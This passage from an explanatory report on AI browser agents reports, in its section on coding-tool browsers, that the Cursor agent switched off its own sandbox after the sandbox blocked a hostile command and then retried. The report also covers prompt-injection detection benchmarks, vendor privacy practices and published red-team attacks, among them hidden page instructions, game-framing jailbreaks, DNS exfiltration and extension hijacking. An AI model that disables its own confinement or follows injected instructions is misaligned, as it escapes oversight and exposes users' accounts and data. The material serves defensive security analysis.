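To save time, the scan runs while the acting model plans its next step. The model may therefore start reading the thread before the scan finishes. If it does, the user's safety depends on the system delaying the next action until the scan is complete.

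### The benchmark and its results

The team built a benchmark of 14,719 pages, with 11,039 for training the classifier and 3,680 for testing it. They based the pages on 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users, then generated the attacks. There are 11 types of attack, from crude commands to instructions in other languages, and they appear in hidden and visible parts of a page.

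Most of the pages also contain harmless "distractors", such as hidden form fields, that resemble places where attackers hide text. In early experiments without distractors, detectors memorised words common in attacks.

The benchmark's best-known result is a fall in balanced accuracy from about 90% on pages with no distractors to 81% on pages with three. Adding more than three made little further difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages allowed through. Both figures are averages across more than 20 detectors and configurations, not BrowseSafe's own results. The 90% is less certain than the 81% because only 44 test pages had no distractors.

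These are the results for BrowseSafe and three of the other detectors. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 |
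| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 |

BrowseSafe had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. BrowseSafe's speed was a clearer advantage, since the Sonnet 4.5 configurations took 23 to 36 seconds per page.

BrowseSafe detected attacks well on unfamiliar websites but less well in unfamiliar parts of a page. When the team left some placements out of the training data, F1 on those placements fell to 0.788. Even with full training, balanced accuracy was 99% for attacks in hidden page comments but 86% for attacks in visible paragraphs, which implies that BrowseSafe missed roughly a quarter of the visible ones. Attackers posting on a forum can usually add only visible text. The 2025 version also could not check images, although Brave had already attacked Comet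 through screenshots.

### F1 and realistic base rates

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe's F1 score is 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841), or 0.904. The Decoder reported a detection rate of 91% and concluded that nearly 10% of attacks got through. But the detection rate is the recall, 84.1%, so the scanner missed about 16% of attacks.

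F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and about half of the test pages contained one. BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy of 91.2% and recall of 84.1% imply that it allowed through 98.3% of harmless pages (2 × 91.2% − 84.1%) and flagged about 1.7%, compared with the team's target of 1%.

Attacks are much rarer on the real web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages over about a year. The researchers added other suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three large models vote on whether each page contained an attack. The vote found attacks on only 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its flags would have been correct.

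Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages the agent read. If the deployed classifier had BrowseSafe's published error rates and one in ten of its flags were correct, about one page in 450 would contain an attack. The following table applies those error rates to 100,000 pages.

| Pages with an attack | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
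| 1 in 2 | 42,050 | 7,950 | 850 | 98% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 841 | 159 | 1,683 | 33% | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 | 16 | 1,698 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 1,700 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

The detector is equally good in every row. But when one page in 1,000 contains an attack, it flags about 20 harmless pages for every attack it catches, and it misses 16 of the 100 attacks.

False alarms also accumulate during a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and each has an independent 1.7% chance of being flagged, the scanner has a 29% chance of blocking at least one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some systems could accept false alarms on 5% or even 10% of harmless pages to catch more attacks. At 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 pages would be 64%.

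### Permissions and approvals around the scanner

Besides scanning pages, Perplexity restricts the agent's tool permissions and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, according to Sharma's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*. The assistant pauses for actions such as logins and purchases, according to The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards*. Users can also follow the assistant's reasoning step by step in a side panel.

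A pause before logins would not protect an account that is already open. In the Trail of Bits attacks, the user was already signed in to Gmail, and the assistant leaked the messages without making a purchase. The tool restrictions also leave the agent with a lot of power. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Comet's advanced features required permission to view the screen, send email, read contacts and change calendar events.

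### What scanning adds when accounts stay open

A scanner, like a model trained to resist attacks, can catch hostile text on a site that the task needs. A separate scanner is also useful because a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an attack, the same model had flagged it when asked only to look for attacks.

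The researchers also trained two much smaller detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, mostly on attacks found on real websites. The text detector reached an F1 of 0.98 and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when it read a page's underlying code. It did less well on the simplified versions of pages that many agents read instead. The screenshot detector reached an F1 of 0.93 and partly fills the gap in the 2025 version.

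Chen and colleagues then put the text detector in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and attacked it on 1,024 tasks. If an attack failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, up to 64 times.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
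| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector stopped most of the original attacks that would have worked, but it only slowed an adaptive attacker. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used pages that the detector had allowed through. In some of the other 14, blocking the page helped the attacker, whose aim was to disrupt the task. Users might not notice many of the attacks, because the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as a file or message.

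Another model might resist better than Flash-Lite, and a real attacker may not be able to watch an agent fail 64 times. But Perplexity has published BrowseSafe, so attackers can run it themselves and revise an attack until it passes before posting it. Testers at the security company Lasso reported a 36% bypass rate within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

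*Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any class of them. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) also says there is no way to block prompt injections "as a class".

A scanner reduces the number of attacks that reach the agent, but it doesn't limit the damage from those that get through. If the scanner misses a hostile comment and the model follows it, an agent with access to Gmail can leak as much of the mailbox as it could without a scanner. Scanning is therefore a weak main defence for an agent with access to the user's accounts.

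In both the Trail of Bits and Brave tests, the user had asked only for a summary of a page. Brave questioned whether a browser needs access to the user's email for that. A fixed rule barring the agent from opening other sites during a summary would have stopped all of these attacks, however the attacker worded them. But the rule would be too strict for someone who asks Comet to answer their email, because the agent has to open the mailbox and read what strangers have sent. A scanner would be more useful for that task, along with a pause before each reply goes out.

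## What page data leaves the computer

Even without an attack, an AI browser usually has to send private pages to the vendor's servers. Suppose a patient opens a page on a hospital's website that shows their name, the date of an appointment and the word "colonoscopy". They ask the browser's assistant whether they can eat breakfast on the morning of the appointment.

### From the appointment page to the server

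The hospital's encryption protects the page only until it reaches the browser. The agent's code then copies the page's text, takes a screenshot, or both, and sends the result to the vendor with the user's question. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini in Chrome collects the address and content of the current tab and any other tabs the user has shared. Some of that content may not be visible to the user.

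With Claude in Chrome, a user may share a page before asking anything. Anthropic warns that the extension takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, and advises against opening it while viewing sensitive information.

The request can also include data from outside the page. If the patient asks Gemini to find a page visited last week, Gemini collects the relevant addresses from Chrome's history. Since July 2026, users of ChatGPT's Chrome extension have been able to refer to their open tabs in a question (Digital Trends, 2026). OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a stricter rule for browsing history in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex must ask for permission each time it uses the history, and the user cannot grant permanent access.

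The agent may need to send only one copy of the page to answer a question, but it needs to send a new copy at almost every step of a task. If the patient asks it to move the appointment, the agent may send the hospital's calendar, a form with the patient's date of birth, and the confirmation page.

Some vendors then pass the request to another company. Firefox's optional AI mode, Smart Window, can answer questions about pages and organise tabs. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* says that the prompt goes to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to a model provider. The provider sees Mozilla's network address instead of the user's, but still receives the patient's name if the page text includes it.

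After the model replies, the vendor may save the conversation, the screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. A saved reply can reveal private details from a page even after the vendor has deleted its copy of the page. For example, advice not to eat before Tuesday's colonoscopy reveals the appointment.

### Storage, training and deletion

According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Edge's consumer agent keeps screenshots for up to 30 days, or until the user deletes the conversation. But Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, so a reply about a colonoscopy, for example, can remain stored for more than a year after the screenshot is deleted.

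Google also keeps activity for 18 months by default when the "Keep activity" setting is on. This activity includes information from websites the user visits with Gemini. Google says it logs page content "temporarily" but does not say for how long, and the content does not appear in the activity list. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours, but the user loses access to some connected apps, including Gmail.

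Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google keeps copies of those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this offers less protection when a chat contains a name and an appointment. Microsoft also has people review some Copilot conversations and offers no way to opt out.

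The companies differ most on training. Google uses saved activity to train its models. Microsoft trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out or belongs to an exempt group, such as people under 18. Microsoft says it removes identifying details first and never trains on the agent's screenshots. Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans choose whether to allow training. If they do, it may keep their data in de-identified form for up to five years. Brave and Mozilla say they do not train on this data.

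A setting that allows training on chats can also cover web pages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide, written before the browser was retired, describes a separate switch for training on browsed pages, which was off by default. But if the user had allowed training on chats, OpenAI could also train on pages attached to a question in the sidebar, so the appointment page could become training data even with the browsing switch off.

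Atlas also had browser memories, an optional feature that recorded facts about the user's browsing. OpenAI summarised pages on its servers, deleted the pages immediately afterwards and deleted the summaries within seven days. Filters were supposed to exclude medical records. The resulting memories lasted longer, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users that deleting their ChatGPT chats does not delete the memories. Uninstalling Atlas may not delete them either.

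The table compares the current products for people using their own accounts. Companies often have different terms.

| Product | What it sends | How long the vendor keeps it | Training | What the user can delete | What the model does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Content and address of the current tab and shared tabs | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity off; up to 3 years after human review | Yes, if activity is on | Saved activity, except reviewed chats | Passwords in Google's password manager |
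| Brave | Question, conversation and necessary page content | No retention, according to Brave | No | All data from the agent's sessions | Cookies and site data from the ordinary profile |
| Edge, consumer | Screenshots of the tabs in use; other open tabs are available | Screenshots up to 30 days; conversations 18 months | Conversations, unless the user opts out or is exempt; never screenshots | Conversations and their screenshots | Autofill data, saved passwords and wallet |
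| Claude in Chrome | Page text and screenshots of the tabs in use | No fixed period for saved chats; up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years if used for training | If the user allows it | Chats; not stated for records of action checks | Passwords filled in by 1Password |
| OpenAI's Codex extension | Page text and screenshots that Codex uses | Not stated | Depends on account settings | Depends on account settings | Not stated |
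| Comet | Open tab and relevant history | 30 days for queries classed as personal | Not checked | Data sent to Perplexity | Not checked; passwords are stored on the computer |
| Firefox Smart Window | Question, relevant memories and browsing data | No chat logs without permission | No | Individual memories | The model provider does not receive the user's IP address |

The Comet entries come from *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser* (2025), a news report of the company's statements, not from Perplexity's privacy policy. Perplexity may therefore have published a rule for an item marked "Not checked".

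Brave makes some of the strongest promises in the table. It says its servers receive only what they need to answer, collect no identifiers that can be linked to the user and retain no personal data. It also extends its no-logs policy to the agent. These promises limit what Brave keeps, but the patient's page still has to reach a model.

### Where privacy and security conflict

Withholding data from the model usually improves both privacy and security. Edge's ban on saved form data, for example, keeps the patient's home address from both a hostile page and Microsoft's model. Brave's separate profile similarly protects accounts the agent has not logged in to.

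Limiting which sites an agent can work on can also protect privacy. In Edge's recommended Balanced setting, the consumer agent still asks before it works on an unfamiliar site, so it should need the patient's approval before it takes screenshots of a small clinic's website.

Chrome's published design withholds frames from unrelated origins, so the model doesn't receive the contents of an advertisement in such a frame. But Google's privacy notice doesn't include this limit for Gemini in Chrome, so users can't rely on it for privacy. Hiding data on the screen doesn't reliably keep it from the model either, since researchers have found agents that can read masked password fields.

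Security checks, however, often need more data. When Anthropic records an action check, it can keep a screenshot, which could help engineers investigate a mistake but may also show the patient's appointment. Anthropic's support page doesn't specify how long the company keeps these records or whether deleting the chat removes them.

The risk is greater for a hospital employee, who may open hundreds of patients' records in a day. US health-privacy law generally requires a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company handles those records. Anthropic's agreement does not cover Claude in Chrome, even after a hospital's administrator turns it on.

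Real browsing data also helps companies improve their defences through tools such as Perplexity's attack benchmark and Anthropic's library of attacks. Brave would have trouble doing the same under a strict no-logs policy. It can still collect reports from volunteers and outside researchers, but it may learn about some attacks later than a company that keeps its users' pages.

### The Cognitive Firewall

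Running some checks on the user's computer could reduce this conflict. In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) tested a three-layer design. First, a browser extension on the user's computer uses Gemini Nano, a small model built into Chrome, to help look for text that a page hides from people but not from the agent's model. A larger model on a server then reads the remaining text, looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. Finally, fixed rules on the user's computer check each web request before the browser sends it.

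The rules check both the destination and the type of request. Answering the patient's question about breakfast only requires reading, so the rules would block a request to cancel the appointment, even on the hospital's own site.

Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 test samples. About a third were ordinary tasks, and the other 678 or so were attacks.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
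| Hidden-text check on the computer | 86.9% |
| Hidden-text check and server model | 39.2% |
| Both of these and the fixed rules | 0.88% |

In their summary, Lan and Kaul write that the local check missed 86.9% of "semantic" attacks, which rely on persuasive wording. But their detailed results show that it missed 86.9% of all attacks. The hidden-text check stopped only 89 attacks, although 240 of the samples used hidden text, so it missed most of the attacks it was designed to catch.

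Local checks are still useful. The fixed rules, which also run on the user's computer, stopped nearly all the attacks that got past the server model. Lan and Kaul did not test the two local layers without the server, so the results don't show how much the server model adds to them.

The success rate below 1% is hard to apply to real browsing. The samples were artificial, and Lan and Kaul counted every attack as successful when no defence was running, whereas a real agent would ignore some of them. They also tried 300 attacks designed by someone who knew the defences, and two succeeded. But those attacks used only three prepared strategies, which is much easier to defend against than an attacker who revises the attack after each failure.

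The two successful attacks got past the fixed rules by manipulating the model that decides whether a task needs permission to change anything. Once the model granted that permission, the rules allowed the harmful action. The system also blocked 1.7% of ordinary tasks, and its hidden-text check cannot read instructions inside images.

The privacy benefit is small for a page without an attack. If the hidden-text check finds an attack, the page never leaves the computer. The patient's appointment page contains none, so its text goes to the server. In the prototype, Lan and Kaul ran the server model themselves to imitate a company's private cloud. A hospital could also run the model itself to keep the text within its own systems, but most patients could not.

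### What an outsider can verify

An outsider can check what leaves a computer by recording the browser's network traffic. *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers* describes such a test of Comet. The author, who has worked for Brave, turned off the assistant and every option in Comet's privacy and security settings, cleared the browsing data and typed in the address of a personal website. Comet still sent that address to Perplexity's search-suggestion service. A newer version did the same in June 2026.

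The author works in a competing part of the industry, but anyone with the same tools can repeat the test. The test shows that Comet sent a web address, which in the patient's case might include the name of a clinic. It doesn't show that Perplexity stored the address, so the title's reference to an entire browsing history goes beyond the evidence.

Researchers can also run this kind of test on a larger scale. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) presents a framework for auditing how AI assistants track and profile people, along with software that others can use. The study covers Chrome extensions that answer questions about searches and pages, including one from Perplexity with 500,000 users. Unlike those extensions, most of the products compared here can also click and type, so they need their own audits.

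Network traffic doesn't show what a company does with the data it receives. Users cannot confirm that Brave keeps no logs, that Microsoft deletes screenshots after 30 days or that Google leaves a chat out of training. Independent auditors can inspect a company's internal controls, but their audits don't always cover its browser. OpenAI, for example, told business customers that its Atlas browser was outside the scope of its security certifications.

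Confidential computing can make some promises about servers verifiable. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the server's own operating system cannot read. The hardware also signs a report identifying the model and code running there, which software can check before sending any private text.

Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* announced this protection for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, in the test version of Leo. Brave itself checks the report and shows the user a green label if it is valid. The user no longer has to trust the company hosting the model, but still has to trust Brave's label. Brave plans to move the check closer to the user's browser. DuckDuckGo offers two models with similar protection in its chat service, though that service is not a browser agent.

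If the model runs on the user's computer, the browser does not need to send the page to a server. Leo users can connect a local model, and Atlas offered to create the summaries for its browser memories locally on recent Macs. Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* describes a page-summary feature that works locally on supported devices and otherwise sends the page to Mozilla. Outsiders can test these claims by monitoring network traffic while the model runs. However, summarising a page is easier than completing a task on several sites, and Lan and Kaul found that their small local model did not reliably recognise manipulation.

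An agent's actions can reveal private information even when its model runs locally. *AgentTell* (2026) studies whether agents that read private information on one site reveal it through their actions on another, without any attack and even when the user has forbidden it. For example, the patient might ask the agent to check the appointment and then order a week's groceries. If the agent chooses only low-fibre food because it has read about the colonoscopy, the supermarket could infer a medical reason, even though the agent typed nothing about the hospital.

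## What outside researchers found when they attacked AI browsers

An attack usually does harm only if it misleads the model and the agent has enough access to carry it out. Most of the figures vendors publish measure how well the model resists being misled. Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead assumed that some prompt injection would eventually work, and examined what the rest of the browser would still prevent.

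### Seven AI browsers and the same-origin policy

The two researchers tested the latest stable versions of seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They put small test pages on two domains, each naming different animals that a fictional Alice liked. For example, one page mentioned cats and contained a frame from the other domain that mentioned horses. If an agent included horses in its answer when asked about the page, it had read content from both origins.

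A "yes" in the table means that the researchers saw the agent do it at least once. They repeated failed requests at least three times in new chats. A "no" may mean that the browser prevented the behaviour or only that the model refused.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
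| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The last three products look safest partly because they could do the least. For Brave, the study tested Leo, the assistant in the stable browser. It didn't cover Brave's agent with a separate profile, which was then available only in test builds. When the researchers tried Copilot, its reply was that it could not control a site, so they did not test the agent Microsoft previewed the previous October either. They also chose permissive settings for two of the other products, letting Claude act without asking and giving Atlas's agent the user's logins.

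The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas. Their test page contained a frame from another origin. When they asked the agent for a summary, it read the frame and followed the page's instructions to put the frame's text into a form that sent it to the page's owner.

The theft also worked in reverse, with the frame taking text from the page around it. This is more dangerous because sites with private data generally refuse to load inside a stranger's page, or load there without the user's login, but advertisements often appear inside pages where the user is logged in. If a free email service shows an advertisement in a frame, a hostile advertiser could use the agent to steal the message the user has open.

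In Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet, the researchers found only the preconditions for this theft. All three agents could read a frame from another origin and type into a page, but they refused to follow a simple instruction planted in a test page. The researchers did not try to develop a more sophisticated instruction, so their results don't show that an attacker could have stolen data from these products at the time.

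Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that such products are only as safe as their defences against prompt injection. That may be too harsh on Chrome, which also has a separate critic and approval steps, but without a working injection the researchers could not test whether those would have stopped the theft. Their results do cast doubt on whether Chrome hides frames from unrelated origins, as Google had said it would. Gemini read the test frame, so either the limit was not yet active or it did not apply to this kind of request.

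Claude in Chrome had the extra power to run its own scripts in any page or frame. In one test, instructions in a frame led it to change the surrounding page, though only after the researchers confirmed the action. An attacker whose injection succeeded could use this power to act on another site as the user.

The researchers also describe a risk that doesn't require a prompt injection. Atlas, Chrome and Comet could all draw on earlier chats about other sites. If a user once asked about a fake bank page, the agent might later give the fraudster's phone number as the bank's. This could happen even if the model recognised the page as fake at the time, because the chat history might not keep the number linked to that page.

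All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection; the Atlas demonstration had used a simplified one. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press.

The paper recommends that people avoid AI browsers for now. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise people to proceed with caution, and warn particularly about Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts.

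Other academic teams reached similar conclusions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that AI browsers often carried data between origins even without an attack. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, argue that agents also undermine Chrome's second barrier, the separation of sites into different processes, because agents often have to work across those processes.

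### How Trail of Bits combined small failures

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published working attacks on several AI browsers and a general explanation of why they worked. The firm divides an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the agent's conversation with the user, the outside servers that run the model, the sites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Data can move between these zones in four improper ways.

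In "injection", untrusted text from the internet enters the conversation. In "context in", private data from the user's sites enters the conversation and usually then goes to the model's servers. In "context out", the agent sends something from the conversation to the internet. These three flows closely match Willison's conditions for data theft.

The fourth flow, "reverse context in", goes from the conversation into the user's sites or browser. Trail of Bits used it to make an agent silently log the user in to an attacker's account. A user who doesn't notice might then upload a tax return to that account, where the attacker can read it. The attack doesn't have to take any data out of the user's own accounts, so a defence that looks only for leaks could miss it.

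The testers compare several of their attacks with two older types. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted site to deliver a hostile script, and the visitor's browser runs it as though the site had written it. The script may arrive in a link ("reflected") or stay on the site, for example in a comment ("persistent"). In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookies.

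| Flows combined | Harm shown | Older attack it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The agent gives false answers | Reflected cross-site scripting |
| Injection and context out | The agent leaks the conversation | Reflected cross-site scripting |
| Injection, context in and context out | The agent leaks private data from another site | Cross-site request forgery |
| Injection and context out, within one site | The agent leaks Instagram contacts or messages | Persistent cross-site scripting |
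| Injection and reverse context in | The agent logs the user in to the attacker's account or adds false entries to the browsing history | None given |

In the Instagram attack, the attacker only had to send a direct message and wait for the user to ask for a summary. The hostile message and the private ones were on the same site, so a rule that separates origins could not isolate them from each other. The rule could still stop the agent from sending the private messages to another site, but Trail of Bits notes that an agent able to type could leak them through Instagram's own chat.

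The comparison with cross-site scripting is limited in the same way as the one with SQL injection. Developers can stop a browser from running code in a visitor's comment, but they cannot guarantee that a model won't follow instructions in it. Defenses against request forgery may carry over better to AI browsers because they depend on where a request came from, not on what the text means.

Limits on outgoing requests also proved weak. Even when an agent could contact only approved domains, the testers got data out through domain name (DNS) lookups and ordinary search queries. A browser maker that relies on a list of approved domains therefore has to control lookups and searches as well as page visits.

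Trail of Bits' main short-term recommendation is to give the agent's tools a separate browser. This resembles Brave's design and would block both "context in" and "reverse context in". As in Brave, the agent could still give false answers or leak what the user had typed into the chat. For the longer term, the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents.

Trail of Bits left the products unnamed after the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so the study can't be used to compare products. It also gives no success rates. The study does cover one further risk, which doesn't come from the model. Many AI browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an attacker could mislead the agent into opening a page that exploits a bug Google has already fixed in Chrome.

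### Misleading invitations and false scenarios

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity showed that attacks on named products can do serious harm. The attacker only had to place hostile text in a calendar invitation, an email or a social media post. According to CTech, the user did not have to click anything.

The harm depended largely on what each agent could access. Comet's agent could read and write local files, and SC Media reports that an invitation gave the attackers control of an entire PC in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. The researchers also used Comet to steal every password in a user's 1Password account and change the master password. Keeping passwords from the model at login does little to protect them if the agent can operate the password manager.

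In Atlas, the agent made private code repositories public. In Edge, it opened a malicious site that ran malware in the background. Claude's extension sent phishing emails, and it could log in to accounts protected by a second factor by waiting for the one-time code to arrive in the user's inbox. Emailed codes are a safeguard only if the account holder alone can read the email, which is no longer true when an agent has access to the mailbox.

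Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported to it. The other vendors said they could not reproduce some of theirs, had seen them before, or did not think they were worth fixing.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June test in which the security company LayerX tried to make agents ignore their safety rules. A hostile page presented the agents' task as a game in which the normal rules did not apply. The test covered Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension and three smaller products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. All six agents copied login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and sent them to the attacker.

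The attack required the user to be logged in to GitHub and to bring the agent to the hostile page. The model's own judgement failed as a protection, since none of the six agents recognised the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless file instead of real credentials, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas and Anthropic attempted a fix that failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies did not respond. Teaching the model to recognise one fictional game may not protect it against the next. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading from a logged-in account, which would work here if the user questioned why a puzzle required access to GitHub. Restricting each task to a list of allowed origins could also have blocked the theft, provided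 that the model approving new sites was not misled too.

LayerX also attacked Claude's extension by changing what the model saw on the screen. CyberScoop reported that the researchers removed labels marking information as sensitive and then got Claude to share files with an outside server. A model that judges an action by the words around a button can make a reasonable decision from false information. This is a particular problem for a checking model that relies on the same screenshot.

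### Hostile extensions

In BragJack, an attack that the security company Forever Security published in September 2026, the attacker sends the agent a request directly, as if it came from the user, instead of hiding instructions in a page. The victim must first install a hostile browser extension, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). The extension needs only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic.

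In all five products, the browser component that clicks or reads the screen accepts commands only from a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. The extension inserted its own code into that page and issued commands from there. The browser checked which page sent the commands but did not prevent an extension from altering that page.

| Product | What the extension could do | Fix |
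|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone | January 2026 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, and take screenshots | Not confirmed |
| Edge | Control the agent | July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Not confirmed |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Not confirmed |

The Chrome flaw is the one Google fixed shortly before launching auto browse. The other four findings were new. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) explains that Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity domains, including a test domain that was less protected than the main site. In Edge, the researcher exploited a timing flaw in the switch between thinking and acting modes.

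Comet was again the worst affected because its agent had the broadest powers. In the demonstration, the agent opened a test account's inbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*.

Training a model to distrust web pages offers little protection against BragJack, because the attacker's request arrives through the same channel as the user's requests. A model that checks the agent's actions has the same problem if it compares them with the forged request, because sending the emails matches that request. Fixed limits that don't depend on the request could still help, such as a rule that the agent can never read local files. So could an approval prompt, if it appears somewhere the extension cannot reach.

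### Browsers built into coding tools

AI coding tools increasingly include a small browser so that the agent can preview a website it is building. In research published in October 2026, Forever Security tested five of these tools against three ordinary browser rules: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that one of the rules failed in every tool.

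| Tool | Protection that failed | What the attacker needed first | Status on 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Keeping pages from running commands | The developer opens a hostile page and approves a command | Fixed 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Showing the true address | The developer opens a hostile page | Fixed 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Limiting a local page to its project folder | The developer opens a hostile project and clicks a link | No longer open |
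| VS Code | Limiting a local page to its project folder | The same | Open |
| Codex | No folder limit | The same | Open |

In the last three tools, a single local file could read the rest of the disk. Forever Security's test collected passwords, access keys and other credentials from the researchers' own machine. Claude Desktop and VS Code had a rule against this, but it covered only the page, not the background scripts the page could start. An attacker could therefore bypass this deterministic check without misleading a model.

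The Cursor attack is more troubling because, after Cursor's sandbox blocked the hostile command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack doesn't work every time, but an agent should not control the sandbox that confines it. Edge and Brave follow this principle by barring their agents from the browser's settings.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports on the grounds that developers must first confirm that they trust a project folder. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Gal Weizman, who led the research, argues that the trust prompt provides "zero protection" because developers can't use the tools without accepting it. This is a stronger objection than prompt fatigue because it applies even to careful developers.

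### Attacks on real users

The attacks on agents described so far were demonstrations. The file LayerX stole was harmless, the University of Washington researchers used their own accounts, and Forever Security knew of no real attack using BragJack.

There is good evidence that attackers are trying to mislead browser agents. The hostile pages that Chen and colleagues collected came largely from the traffic of a deployed agent, and Anthropic found some of the attacks in its library by monitoring real use. But finding an attack on a page doesn't show that an agent followed the instructions or that anyone lost data. Some of the pages may also be pranks or other researchers' tests.

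Hostile extensions are confirmed to have stolen users' data. TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* describes two extensions, with more than 900,000 users between them, that posed as AI sidebars. They requested permission to collect anonymous usage data, but every 30 minutes they sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to an outside server. The campaign shows that BragJack's main precondition is realistic, although the extensions did not take control of a browser agent.

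Zargarov's *AiFrame* found another 30 extensions posing as AI assistants, with more than 260,000 users. They could send the text of any page the user was viewing, including pages behind a login, to a remote server. That server controlled much of their behaviour, so the operators could change it after the Chrome Web Store had reviewed the code. The store had featured several of the extensions. The 260,000 figure counts all users, whether or not the operators are known to have taken their data.

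A lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that browser agents are safe. A misled agent's actions look like the account holder's, and the agent may still complete the user's task. CyberScoop reports that an attacker can also have the model delete emails that would reveal the attack.

Attackers may also have had little need to target agents so far, because an ordinary malicious extension can collect the conversations of hundreds of thousands of people without misleading a model.

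## Research designs that restrict sites and web requests

If a page can still mislead the model, the software around the model has to limit what the agent does next. Three published designs try to do this. A rule from Trail of Bits and a system called SOPGuard restrict how data moves between origins, and ceLLMate checks each web request against what the task needs.

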